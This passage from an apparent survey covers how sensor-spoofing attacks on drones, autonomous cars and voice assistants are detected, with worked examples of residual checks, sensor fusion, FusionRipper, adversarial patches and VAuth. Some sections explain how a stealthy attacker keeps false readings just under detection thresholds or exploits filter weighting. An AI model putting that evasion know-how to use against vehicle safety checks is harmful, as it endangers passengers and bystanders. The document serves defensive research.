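Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, developed a physical-model check for drones and ground robots. When the autopilot tells a drone to tilt by 10 degrees, how the drone reaches that angle depends on its weight, its shape and its control software. The researchers call this relation a control invariant and describe it with two equations:

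x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here u is the target, such as the sideways tilt (roll angle) the autopilot has requested, x is the model's internal state, x′ is its state one step later, and y is the predicted reading. All four-rotor drones share the same general model, and only the numbers in the matrices A, B, C and D differ. The team estimated these numbers from recorded flights, and for one drone about five flights were enough.

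The check averages the squared residuals over a time window. At the end of each window, it resets the total and restarts the model from the vehicle's measured state, so that small modelling errors do not build up. The team based the threshold on the largest error in normal flights. For the roll angle of the IRIS+ drone, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold was 91. The threshold is in squared degrees, so it corresponds to a steady error of √91, or about 9.5 degrees.

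Choi and colleagues tested the check on 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, some on real vehicles and the rest in simulators. Each combination completed 20 normal missions without a false alarm. In another 20 missions per combination, the check detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. In demonstrations on a real drone and a real ground robot, detection took 0.1 seconds for a false roll angle, 0.6 seconds for a false satellite position and 1.1 seconds for a corrupted control setting.

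These results are encouraging but limited. There were no false alarms in 220 missions, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 70. The team also inserted the false values in software instead of sending sound or radio signals to the sensors, and many of the values were easy to spot. In one series of tests, an attack at "10%" strength replaced the roll angle with random values of up to 36 degrees in either direction.

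A subtler attacker would imitate the readings the model predicts. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, the settings of its control software or its next manoeuvre. They acknowledge that a close imitation is possible in theory, and suggest that the vehicle could counter it by occasionally switching to secret control settings and making a few test movements, which the attacker could not predict.

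In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) showed that stealthy attacks are a practical problem. They attacked a real drone, a real ground robot and several simulated vehicles that used this type of check. The check did not detect the attacks, which could crash a vehicle or take it far off course.

### SAVIOR

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) designed the check in *SAVIOR* to limit the damage a hidden attack can do. The check, also called SAVIOR, differs from the earlier one in two ways.

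*A more accurate model.* Choi and colleagues used linear equations, but a drone's motion is not linear. Its vertical acceleration, for example, is

a = (U/m) cos φ cos θ − g

where U is the total thrust, m is the drone's mass, φ and θ are its two tilt angles, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A drone that tilts by 30 degrees in one direction loses about 13% of its lift. SAVIOR uses equations of this kind and estimates the unknown numbers, such as the mass, from flight data. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a nonlinear system with noisy sensors, then predicts the next readings.

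SAVIOR runs a separate CUSUM test on the residuals of each sensor. The test has no fixed window, and its score falls only when the residuals are small, so an attacker cannot benefit from a regular reset.

SAVIOR detected a false satellite-navigation position on a drone after 0.2 seconds. On a model car that followed a lane by camera, it detected a false 0.5 m shift in the lane's position after 0.1 seconds. As in the earlier study, the team inserted the false data in software.

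Quinonez and colleagues also built their own version of the earlier check, with a 3-second window, and compared it with SAVIOR on a drone. SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the earlier check needed a rate of around 40% to detect almost as many. Choi and colleagues had reported no false alarms, but their attacks were conspicuous enough to detect with a high threshold. The attacks in the comparison were probably subtler and required a lower threshold.

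### What a hidden attack can still do

Quinonez and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the model and the threshold and can set a sensor's reading to any value. This attacker chooses the largest false readings that do not trigger an alarm.

Against the earlier check, the attacker's best strategy is to keep the squared residual exactly at the threshold. With the IRIS+ settings, the roll reading could stay 9.5 degrees away from its prediction for the whole flight. Against CUSUM, the attacker can produce one residual of τ + b, which raises the score exactly to the threshold. After that, every residual has to stay at b, which keeps the score there. A more accurate model limits the attacker to smaller residuals, because the designer can choose smaller values of b and τ without causing more false alarms.

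During a 20-second attack on its altitude reading, the drone crashed without an alarm under the earlier check, but under SAVIOR it drifted slightly and returned to the right altitude when the attack ended. Hidden attacks on the gyroscope and on satellite positioning still moved the drone under SAVIOR, though less than under the earlier check.

A hidden attack by definition has a detection rate of zero, so the usual measures are no use for comparing defences against it. The team instead measured how far an attacker could push the drone in 35 seconds, and plotted this distance against the average time between false alarms. The plot shows that a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lets the attacker push the drone farther.

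Wind complicates the choice of threshold. In a simulation, a sudden gust shook the drone in a way the model did not include, and SAVIOR raised a false alarm. Adding a wind sensor to the simulated drone solved the problem. The real flights had too little wind to test this. A wind sensor is also another channel an attacker could target.

### The argument for cross-modal checks

A cross-modal check needs no model of the vehicle's motors or controls if another sensor observes the same thing. Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues call their version "Shared Reality", since it tests whether a vehicle's sensors observe the same physical world. The argument for such checks has four premises:

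1. The attacker controls only some of the channels.
2. The other channels measure enough of the same thing.
3. Honest channels, meaning those that nobody is attacking, rarely disagree.
4. The comparison itself can be trusted.

If all four are true, the check will detect a false reading that differs from the true one by more than the sensors normally disagree. The first two ensure that an unaffected channel contradicts the false one. The third allows a threshold low enough to catch the contradiction without constant false alarms, and the fourth ensures that the alarm reaches the system. The 0.6 m shift shows that errors smaller than the normal disagreement can pass, at least for a while.

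*The attacker controls only some channels.* An attacker who adds 3 m to both the LiDAR and radar readings leaves the residual unchanged. Sensors of different modalities protect against this better than copies of the same sensor. A laser pulse that deceives a LiDAR has no effect on a radar, whereas two microphones in one phone may both record the same ultrasonic command. But some attacks deceive a camera and a LiDAR with a single physical object. SAVIOR, by Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, similarly does not cover attackers who can falsify every sensor and motor signal.

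*The other channels measure enough of the same properties.* A LiDAR and a radar can both measure the distance to a car, but neither can detect the colour of a traffic light, so a false green light in the camera image would not conflict with their data. The sensors also have to cover the same area, because a forward-facing radar cannot detect a pedestrian beside the car.

*Unattacked channels rarely disagree.* If the radar in the example had a standard deviation of 1 m instead of 0.3 m, the 3 m shift would give a z of just under 3 and would pass the check. Timing errors and differences in what each sensor can detect also increase normal disagreement. A designer then has to accept either more false alarms or larger undetected attacks.

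*The comparison itself can be trusted.* The check relies on its own software and on correct information about the sensors' positions and timing. An attacker who can change any of these may be able to make a false reading look consistent. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the control program that contains their check. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues say that a check meant to withstand malicious software has to run in a protected part of the system, such as the operating system's kernel.

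### Detecting a conflict without knowing which sensor is wrong

Suppose the LiDAR places the car at 23 m and the radar places it at 20 m. An attacker may have added 3 m to the LiDAR reading or subtracted 3 m from the radar reading. Both attacks produce the same pair of readings, so no calculation from these readings alone can show which is false. A system that always discarded the LiDAR reading would keep the false reading if the attacker had altered the radar.

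A third sensor can show which channel is false. If a camera estimates the distance at 20.4 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, its residual with the LiDAR is about 5.1 standard deviations and its residual with the radar is about 0.7. The LiDAR conflicts with both other sensors, which agree with each other, so if at most one channel is false, it must be the LiDAR.

This reasoning fails if the attacker controls two of the three channels and makes them agree, because the correct channel then looks like the false one. One correct channel is enough to reveal a conflict, but a majority vote can identify the false channels only if the correct ones outnumber them. To identify two false channels this way, a vehicle would need at least five channels that measure the same thing.

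The alternative is to have a prior reason to trust one channel. The defence against D-SLAMSpoof, for example, relies on the motion sensors, which makes sense during a laser attack but not during an acoustic one. High precision is not a good reason to trust a channel. The LiDAR is the more precise sensor in the example, but its precision does not make it harder to spoof.

A check may raise an alarm even when the sensors are correct. In the wind simulation, SAVIOR raised an alarm for the drone's roll rate although the gyroscope was measuring a real movement. Choi and colleagues' roll-angle check detected false sensor readings, but also false motor signals and corrupted control settings, both of which actually tilted the drone. The cause of an alarm may also be accidental. An attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same perception error, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026)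 point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically.

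## Why fusing sensors differs from checking them

Whether a vehicle's accurate sensors outweigh a false one depends on how the system combines their readings. Fusion can produce an estimate even when the readings disagree.

### A compromise without an alarm

Take the LiDAR and radar from the earlier example, which measure the distance to a car 20 m ahead with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.3 m. The standard way to combine them weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

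wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The inverse variances are 100 and about 11.1, so the LiDAR gets a weight of 0.9 and the radar a weight of 0.1. If the errors are independent and there is no attack, these weights give the most accurate weighted average.

If an attacker adds 3 m to the LiDAR reading, the fused distance becomes 0.9 × 23 + 0.1 × 20 = 22.7 m. The result is wrong by 2.7 m, so the radar has removed only a tenth of the error. The same change to the radar reading would have moved the result by 0.3 m. Fusion therefore protects this system well against an attack on the radar but hardly at all against one on the LiDAR.

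The fused distance has a standard deviation of 1/√(100 + 11.1), or about 0.095 m. This formula contains the sensors' variances but not their readings, so the result is the same whether the readings match or differ by 3 m. Planning software that receives "22.7 m, give or take 10 cm" gets no indication that the radar reading was different. The normalised residual test would have raised an alarm on the same two readings.

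Adding a third sensor that isn't under attack makes little difference. The camera from the same example, which put the car at 20.4 m, lowers the fused distance only from 22.7 m to 22.6 m. The fused distance stays close to the LiDAR reading even though the other two sensors disagree with it. Taking the median of the three readings would give 20.4 m, which is much better during this attack. But the median is less accurate the rest of the time, because it doesn't account for how precise the LiDAR is, and it doesn't raise an alarm.

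Extra sensors can help an attacker when a system combines detections instead of distances, because each one is another target. If a car brakes for any obstacle that at least one sensor reports, the attacker can create a false obstacle by fooling any one of them. Requiring all the sensors to report the obstacle before the car brakes lets the attacker hide a real one in the same way.

### Weights that change over time

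Many localisation systems combine their sensors with a Kalman filter, which recalculates the weights at every step. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found that 14 of the 18 papers on fusion-based localisation at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used a Kalman filter.

The filter first predicts the vehicle's position from its last estimate and its motion sensors. It then corrects the prediction x with a new measurement z, such as a GPS position. In one dimension, the correction is

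x̂ = x + K(z − x), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. The gain K is the weight of the new measurement. It is close to 0 when the filter is sure of its prediction and close to 1 when the measurement seems much more reliable.

Most such filters also discard measurements that are too far from the prediction. A common rule rejects a measurement if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds 3.841, which happens about 5% of the time in normal operation.

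Suppose the GPS has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, K is 0.2 and the filter accepts GPS positions up to 0.22 m away, so one false position can move the estimate by at most about 4 cm. If the prediction's standard deviation rises to 0.2 m, K is 0.8 and the limit is 0.44 m, so one false position can move the estimate by up to 35 cm, eight times as far.

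This is dominance, where the fused result follows whichever channel the filter currently weights most heavily. The outlier rule can then make the error harder to correct. Suppose false GPS positions have pulled the estimate 1 m off course, and the filter's estimated uncertainty has fallen again. A correct LiDAR position is now 1 m from the prediction, so the filter rejects it as an outlier. This happens because the rule, a residual test, compares each sensor with the filter's own estimate, which the attacker has already changed.

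### GPS spoofing against Apollo

Shen and colleagues demonstrated this on the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo. The software combines GPS, motion sensors and a LiDAR method that matches the surroundings to a detailed map, and Baidu had reported an average error of about 5 cm. In their scenario, the attacker follows the victim's car and transmits false satellite signals that shift its GPS position to one side. The car tries to stay in the centre of its lane, so if its estimated position drifts to the right, it steers to the left.

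The researchers first looked for the largest error an attacker could cause in ten seconds. They tried false positions up to 10 m from the true one at each GPS update, starting from different moments in a recorded drive. In 76% of these windows, the best attack they found moved the estimate by less than 0.9 m, the distance needed to take a car off a local road. Fusion limited the error because Apollo received five LiDAR positions for every GPS position, and these quickly corrected small errors. In artificial data without sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 cm.

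But in 14% of the windows the error exceeded 2 m, and it grew roughly exponentially. According to its records, the software had begun to reject the LiDAR positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It was much more likely when the filter was already uncertain about the car's position (odds ratio of about 21) or when the LiDAR method reported high uncertainty (about 12). Ordinary sensor noise and inaccuracies in the LiDAR method cause both kinds of uncertainty.

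An attacker in the car behind cannot observe these uncertainties directly, so the FusionRipper attack has two stages. The attacker first applies a small, constant shift and waits until the victim drifts unusually far from the centre of its lane, which suggests that the filter is giving the GPS a high weight. The attacker then increases the shift rapidly.

The team tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives and counted an attack as successful if it moved the estimate far enough within two minutes. The threshold for leaving the road was 0.9 m on local roads and 1.9 m on highways. The threshold for entering the oncoming lane was 2.4 m on local roads and 2.9 m on highways. The success rate on every drive was at least 97% for leaving the road and at least 91% for entering the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average.

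The attack needed both stages to work reliably. On Apollo's own recording, the complete attack took the car off the road in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the constant shift alone, 10% for the growing shift alone and under 4% for random false positions. Fusion therefore stopped most simple attacks but rarely stopped the one designed to exploit how it weights its sensors.

For five of the six drives, the researchers had no suitable map for the LiDAR method, so they gave the software the true position instead. The attack still worked because the filter discarded these readings, even though they were perfectly accurate.

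These success rates are for the best of many attack settings on each drive. When the researchers chose the settings using other drives, the average success rates fell to 84% and 81%. They also altered the GPS data in software and did not attack a real car. In a simulator running all of Apollo, the attack made the car hit a barrier or a stop sign. Two other Kalman filter designs were even easier to attack, but both had errors of more than 1 m without an attack, so they are weak evidence about commercial systems.

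*The Ghost Navigator*, a later project on GPS spoofing, attacked Apollo's software and two other localisation systems. It reports that the Kalman gain increases with speed, which should favour an attacker, but excludes high-speed attacks because spoofing a fast-moving car is difficult in practice.

A camera that detects lane markings could have revealed that Apollo's car was leaving its lane. According to Shen and colleagues, the latest version of Apollo at the time detected lane markings but used them only to calibrate the camera. The software therefore did not check the car's estimated position against the markings, even though they contradicted it.

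### Tilt estimation in drones

A channel can take over even if its weight is always small. Drones estimate their tilt by combining a gyroscope, whose errors add up over time, with an accelerometer, which shows the direction of gravity. The accelerometer is noisy from moment to moment but does not drift. (A magnetometer, which works like a compass, does a similar job for the drone's heading.) A simple filter with fixed weights, updated 100 times a second, might calculate the tilt θ as

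θₖ = 0.98(θₖ₋₁ + 0.01ω) + 0.02θₐ

where ω is the gyroscope's rotation rate in degrees per second and θₐ is the tilt according to the accelerometer.

Suppose someone holds the drone level while sound makes the gyroscope report a steady rotation of 10 degrees per second. The gyroscope alone would give a tilt of 100 degrees after ten seconds. With fusion, the accelerometer's readings keep correcting the estimate, and the error settles at 4.9 degrees. The conflict can still be detected, because once the error has settled, the gyroscope's prediction at each step is 5 degrees away from the accelerometer's reading.

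If sound instead makes the accelerometer report a constant tilt of 10 degrees, its weight of 0.02 offers little protection. The gyroscope correctly reports no rotation, but this only makes the filter predict that the tilt will stay at its current estimate. Each step then closes 2% of the remaining gap to the accelerometer reading, so the error reaches 6.4 degrees after half a second and almost the full 10 degrees after three seconds. By then, the prediction and the accelerometer reading nearly match, and the residual is close to zero. A check based only on this residual would have to catch the attack in the first few seconds.

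Real drones usually calculate the weights with a Kalman filter, but the weakness is similar. In *Sensor CON-Fusion* (2018), Nashimoto, Suzuki and colleagues showed that signal injection can defeat a Kalman filter that estimates orientation from these sensors.

IEEE Spectrum's *New security technology detects attacks on sensors controlling numerous applications including drones* describes a detector that Mitsubishi Electric demonstrated on a small drone. The accelerometer and magnetometer readings normally agree closely with the gyroscope readings. The Kalman filter corrects any difference between them, whereas the detector treats such differences as evidence of an attack. According to Mitsubishi Electric, the detector calculates gravity or the Earth's magnetic field in two ways, using intermediate values from the fusion software, and compares the results. This requires no additional hardware.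 The company says that the detector responds to inconsistencies of more than 42%, so it may miss subtler attacks.

### When a neural network does the fusing

In the examples so far, an engineer or a formula sets the weights. A neural network that combines camera and LiDAR data learns them from recorded drives. Nobody is attacking the sensors in these recordings, so training does little to prepare the network for false data in one channel. Its usual output of boxes and confidence scores also has no field for reporting a conflict between sensors.

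Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found evidence in favour of fusion. They built four versions of YOLOv4, a widely used object detector:

- one that used only camera images
- one that used only LiDAR data
- one that merged the two at the input (early fusion)
- one that processed them separately and merged the resulting features just before the final detection step.

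Wang and colleagues call the last version late fusion, although it does not run two complete detectors. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. On unaltered Waymo driving data, early fusion scored 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the LiDAR alone.

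The researchers then altered one channel at a time to cause as many errors as possible. The fusion models usually scored higher than the model that used only the attacked sensor. Early fusion had the clearest advantage when the attack could change the whole image. When the attack could change only the areas around cars, which is closer to what a physical attacker could do, early and late fusion performed almost equally well.

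Training and data format can affect how much a network relies on each sensor. Many detectors start from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues avoided this because such a network might rely on the camera and ignore the LiDAR. They also tested AVOD, an earlier fusion detector, and found it more vulnerable to attacks through the LiDAR than through the camera. They suggest this is because AVOD uses a top-down map that preserves every shift in a LiDAR point, whereas the depth images in their own models partly smooth these shifts out.

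Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, did not solve the problem. After training on attacks that changed the whole image, the early-fusion model's score on unaltered data dropped from 0.361 to 0.200. The model also became less robust to LiDAR attacks and to most image attacks. Training on attacks against both channels at once worked better, but the improvement was small.

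### Deceiving fusion models through the camera

LiDAR usually contributes more to 3D detection than the camera because it measures distance directly. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared versions of five fusion models in *Fusion is Not Enough*. The LiDAR-only versions scored between 0.576 and 0.692 mAP and the complete models between 0.654 and 0.699, so the camera added fairly little. The three camera-only versions with reported results scored at most 0.362. Random noise in the LiDAR data also did much more harm than random noise in the images.

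An attacker can still succeed through the less important channel. Suppose a fused feature c includes an image feature with weight w. If the attacker changes the image feature by Δ, then

c′ = c + wΔ

Training sets w to suit ordinary images, but it does not limit Δ, the change in the image feature. With w = 0.1, a normal variation of 1 in the feature changes c by only 0.1, but an attacker who can change it by 20 changes c by 2. Random noise seldom causes such a large change in a harmful direction, so testing with noise can make a channel seem less influential than it is.

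Cheng and colleagues tested this with printed patches, which are adversarial examples rather than injected signals. They assumed full knowledge of the model and optimised each patch to lower the confidence scores of real objects. The LiDAR data did not change. They tried a 2 by 2.5 m patch on the road, meant to hide everything nearby, and a 1 m square patch on the back of a vehicle, meant to hide only that vehicle.

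| Model | mAP without and with road patch | Vehicle's score without and with patch on it |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

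The patch on the vehicle worked against every model, pushing each one's average score below 0.3, the minimum at which the researchers counted an object as detected. Fusion softened the attack, but not enough to keep the vehicle detected. Scores dropped by an average of 79% for the six fusion models, compared with 90% for the camera-only model.

The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion models. The other models resisted it, including the camera-only model, so fusion does not explain their resistance. The difference probably comes from the part of the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models used a Swin Transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image, so a patch on the road can affect the detection of a pedestrian several metres away. The camera-only model and at least three of the other fusion models used ResNet, which works mainly with small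 neighbouring areas. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its vulnerable areas were more concentrated on the objects.

In a partly physical test, the team printed the road patch, photographed three people standing near it, and combined the photographs with LiDAR data from a similar nuScenes scene. The patch reduced the average confidence score for the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. In another test on recorded data, a larger road patch worked well up to 9 m from the car but had almost no effect at 10 m. The researchers did not test a complete driving system, and they noted that Apollo and Autoware combined finished detections instead of features.

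That design also relies on one sensor more than the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that earlier LiDAR-only attacks on Apollo succeeded because Apollo gave LiDAR detections more weight. The removal attack described earlier showed that attacks through the LiDAR also work on other fusion systems.

The patches left the LiDAR data intact, and the LiDAR-only versions of these models were nearly as accurate as the complete ones, so a separate LiDAR detector would probably still have found the hidden vehicle. Comparing its result with a camera detector's could have revealed the attack, but the fused networks returned only a low score, as they would for an empty road.

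These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Research on fusion has also lagged behind its use. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025, and found that most targeted a single sensor and only a few examined fusion. They warn that attackers can also target the rules a system uses to reconcile conflicting sensors. Some researchers have responded by training fusion models to identify the channel that disagrees with the others, which makes the comparison an explicit part of the model's task.

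## Checks that compare one sensor with another

Different sensors record different physical quantities, so a system can rarely compare their data directly. A cross-modal check must first convert the data from both sensors into a quantity they share, such as the pitch of a voice or the distance to a car. It can detect only errors that change this quantity.

### Matching a voice to the speaker's body

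When someone speaks, their throat, face and chest vibrate, which doesn't happen when an attacker sends an ultrasonic command to their phone. In *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017) used this difference to build VAuth, which compares the microphone recording with one from an accelerometer in the user's glasses, earbuds or necklace. The accelerometer's recordings are too poor for a commercial speech recogniser to transcribe, but they show when the wearer is speaking and at what pitch.

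VAuth starts after the wake phrase and holds back the command until it has finished the comparison:

1. It removes vibrations below 100 Hz, which come from movements such as walking, and converts both recordings to 8,000 samples a second.
2. It shifts one recording in time until the two line up as well as possible.
3. It finds the parts where the accelerometer registered speech and deletes everything else from the microphone recording.
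4. It examines each remaining segment. Vocal folds produce a series of pulses, and VAuth discards a segment if it lasts less than 20 ms, if its pitch lies outside the human range of 80 to 333 Hz, or if the pulses in the two recordings differ too much in their spacing.
5. A classifier decides whether the remaining recordings match. If they do, only this cleaned audio goes to the voice assistant.

The classifier's decision is based on the normalised cross-correlation

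h(t) = (f ⋆ g)(t) / √(‖f‖ ‖g‖)

where f is the accelerometer recording and g is the microphone recording. The numerator shifts one of them by t, multiplies the two point by point and adds up the products. The denominator contains their energies, so that loudness doesn't affect the result. A value near 1 or −1 means that the recordings have the same shape, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

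If the wearer is silent, step 3 should delete an injected command completely. Feng and colleagues compared recordings from a silent wearer, some of which included sudden jolts, against recordings of all 44 basic sounds of English and found no false matches. An attacker would do better to inject a command while the wearer is talking, so VAuth also checks each segment.

In the main study, 18 people spoke 30 commands with the accelerometer in each of the three positions. When the speakers stood still, VAuth accepted more than 97% of the commands on average, a false-alarm rate of just under 3%. Two people had much worse results with the necklace because they spoke quietly. VAuth also worked while people were jogging. When the researchers paired each accelerometer recording with the same person's other commands, VAuth wrongly accepted 0.09% of the pairs. These errors count as misses in a check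 for attacks, though the paper's term for them is false positives.

Longer commands should be harder to fake. For single sounds, VAuth wrongly accepted 0.7% of mismatched pairs. For a command of n sounds, the researchers derived an upper limit on this rate of

e^(−2n(τ − μ)²)

where τ is the matching threshold and μ is the average score of sounds that do not match. If τ is 0.3 higher than μ, the limit is about 17% for 10 sounds and 0.5% for 30. The formula treats the scores as independent, which may not hold if an attacker chooses the sounds.

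Feng and colleagues also tested garbled commands, which a speech recogniser can transcribe but a person cannot understand. They reduced each user's commands to the features that speech recognisers use and rebuilt the sound from those features. The rebuilt commands failed to match the vibrations from the original speech in 99% of 3,240 comparisons.

An adaptive attacker could also target the accelerometer. The researchers aimed white noise straight at it at 90 dB, much louder than conversation, and the accelerometer responded only within 30 cm. But white noise spreads its energy over many frequencies, so a tone at the accelerometer's resonant frequency might work from farther away.

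The VAuth paper does not test ultrasonic, laser or radio commands, but VAuth should stop all of them because none makes the wearer's throat vibrate. That would make it more general than detectors that look for traces of ultrasound, but the user has to wear an accelerometer and wait about 0.4 seconds for each command.

### Matching sound to lip movements

A camera with a view of the speaker's mouth could provide similar evidence without a wearable device. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) used lip movements to protect speech recognisers that combine sound with video of the face.

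Their check uses SyncNet, an existing neural network that measures whether sound and video are synchronised. For each stretch of five video frames, SyncNet calculates how far the video features are from the sound features at time shifts of up to one second in either direction. In a genuine recording, one shift fits much better than the others. The confidence score is

c = (median distance) − (smallest distance)

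If the median distance is 12 and the smallest distance is 6, c is 6. If an attack raises the smallest distance to 10 and leaves the median unchanged, c falls to 2. The check raises an alarm when c is too low.

Ma and colleagues tested this check on short BBC clips, from which the recogniser normally identified 97.2% of the words. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the recogniser, and they digitally added noise to both the sound and the video. One attack calculated the noise in a single step, and the other refined it over many small steps.

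| Attack | Noise limit | Words still recognised | AUROC of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Highest | 10.4% | 0.99 |
| Single step | Lowest | 38.3% | 0.83 |
| Many steps | Highest | 0% | 0.90 |
| Many steps | Lowest | 0.07% | 0.77 |

The many-step attack did more damage and was harder to detect. At the lowest noise limit, the recogniser got almost every word wrong, but a randomly chosen clean clip had a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen attacked one about 23% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.77). In another test, where the attacks made the recogniser transcribe a particular false sentence exactly, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.90.

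None of these attacks was designed to evade SyncNet. An adaptive attacker could optimise the noise to keep the confidence score high while changing the transcript. According to *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025), attacks on audio-visual models can exploit the relationship between sound and image.

Ma and colleagues also altered both the audio and the video in their tests. An ultrasonic command would leave the video unchanged, so the owner's lips would be still or forming other words. This mismatch should be easier to detect than faint noise in a genuine recording, although the researchers did not test it.

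### Matching camera and LiDAR data

*Seeing is Not Always Believing* (Liu and Park, 2021) addresses attacks that cause perception errors in self-driving cars. A system can look for these errors by comparing camera and LiDAR data.

*Object matching* pairs camera and LiDAR boxes, as late fusion does, but treats an unmatched object as a warning. A fake car made of LiDAR points would have no matching camera box, and a pedestrian whom an attacker removed from the point cloud would have no matching LiDAR box.

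This method depends on two learned detectors, each of which sometimes misses real objects. It is also a weak check on distance, which a camera box does not show. The frustum attack exploits this by placing false LiDAR points in line with a real car. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack is designed to keep the camera and LiDAR data consistent.

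*Depth matching* compares distances without first identifying objects. In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework that detects attacks on cameras and LiDARs and identifies the affected sensors. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a thesis from City University of Hong Kong, describes a way to do this with three sensors that together produce two depth maps, for example one from two cameras and the other from a LiDAR.

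Two cameras side by side can measure distance because a nearby object shifts more between their images than a distant one. The distance is

Z = fB / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. Suppose f is 700 pixels and B is 0.54 m. A car 20 m away shifts by 18.9 pixels. If an attacker moves its LiDAR points back to 23 m, the LiDAR data imply a shift of only 16.4 pixels. The difference of 2.5 pixels is large enough to detect if the cameras normally measure the shift to within one pixel.

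At 60 m, the same 3 m error changes the expected shift by only 0.3 pixels, which would be too small to distinguish from normal error. Depth matching is therefore best at detecting false distances close to the vehicle. It also needs detail that the software can find in both images, so it may not give a reliable result for a plain wall or a dark road.

### PhySense: checking labels against physical behaviour

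*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks the labels that a camera-based detector assigns to objects. The main version of the system uses only the camera, so it is closer to PercepGuard than to a comparison of two sensors, but it uses more kinds of evidence than PercepGuard and can also correct a wrong label.

PhySense converts the detector's 2D bounding boxes into 3D positions and tracks each object's size, speed and acceleration. It then collects three kinds of evidence about each object: its fixed attributes (such as texture), its behaviour over time, and its interactions with other objects. For example, a sticker may make a detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but other drivers still slow down at it, which is evidence that the label is wrong.

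To combine this evidence, PhySense uses a conditional random field, a statistical model that chooses the labels of all the objects together. In its general form, the model looks for the set of labels y with the lowest total

E(y) = Σᵢ U(yᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ P(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The term U is high if a label does not fit an object's own attributes and behaviour, and P is high if the labels of two objects do not fit their interaction. The model learns how much weight to give each kind of evidence for each class. If the model's label differs from the detector's, PhySense treats the detector's label as suspect.

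In tests on nuScenes, KITTI and simulated driving, PhySense detected and corrected more than 99% of misclassified objects. Yu and colleagues also tested it on the road with a Tesla Model 3, using printed patches, patterns on a screen and projected light. According to their project page, driving paths with and without PhySense differed by less than 3 cm on average in each direction.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense against adaptive attacks and concluded that it makes attacks considerably harder but is "not bulletproof". To fool it, an attacker has to change how an object seems to move and interact as well as how it looks. But almost all the evidence comes from the camera, so a signal that alters the whole image could affect both the original label and the evidence against it. PhySense is designed to catch objects that the detector misclassifies, not objects that it misses. They also ran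 a few experiments with other sensors, including LiDAR.

### Training a fusion model to find the odd one out

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, built a comparison between channels into the fusion model. They first tested an ordinary fusion model, without this comparison, that detected cars in KITTI from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a stereo depth map from two cameras. Its average precision was 93.5% on clean data. Altering only one channel at a time reduced this to 14.3% for the image, 1.6% for the LiDAR map and 3.6% for the stereo map.

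Averaging the results of three separate networks was no safer, because a single extreme score can outweigh two correct ones.

The improved model has three parts:

1. A separate network for each channel turns its data into features.
2. An odd-one-out network compares the features and estimates the probability that each channel conflicts with the others. It also estimates the probability that all of them agree.
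3. A fusion layer combines the features in several ways, leaving out a different channel each time, and uses the probabilities to weight the results.

For k channels, the output is

z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + … + oₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁

where eᵢ is the result without channel i, oᵢ is the probability that channel i is the odd one out, and the last term uses every channel. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the LiDAR is wrong and 0.1 that all the channels agree, the LiDAR still contributes through the last term, but with a weight of only 0.1.

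During training, Yang and colleagues altered one channel at a time to cause as many errors as possible, and trained the odd-one-out network to identify the altered channel. They did not retrain the networks that extract the features, so on KITTI they trained only about 3.3% of the model's parameters.

The method relies on an honest majority, so it needs at least three channels, and at most one of them can be false.

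The table compares the improved model with ordinary fusion and with a model that never received the attacked channel. The latter's performance shows roughly how well the system could do if it always identified and ignored the attacked channel.

| Task | Altered channel | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out model | Model without that channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
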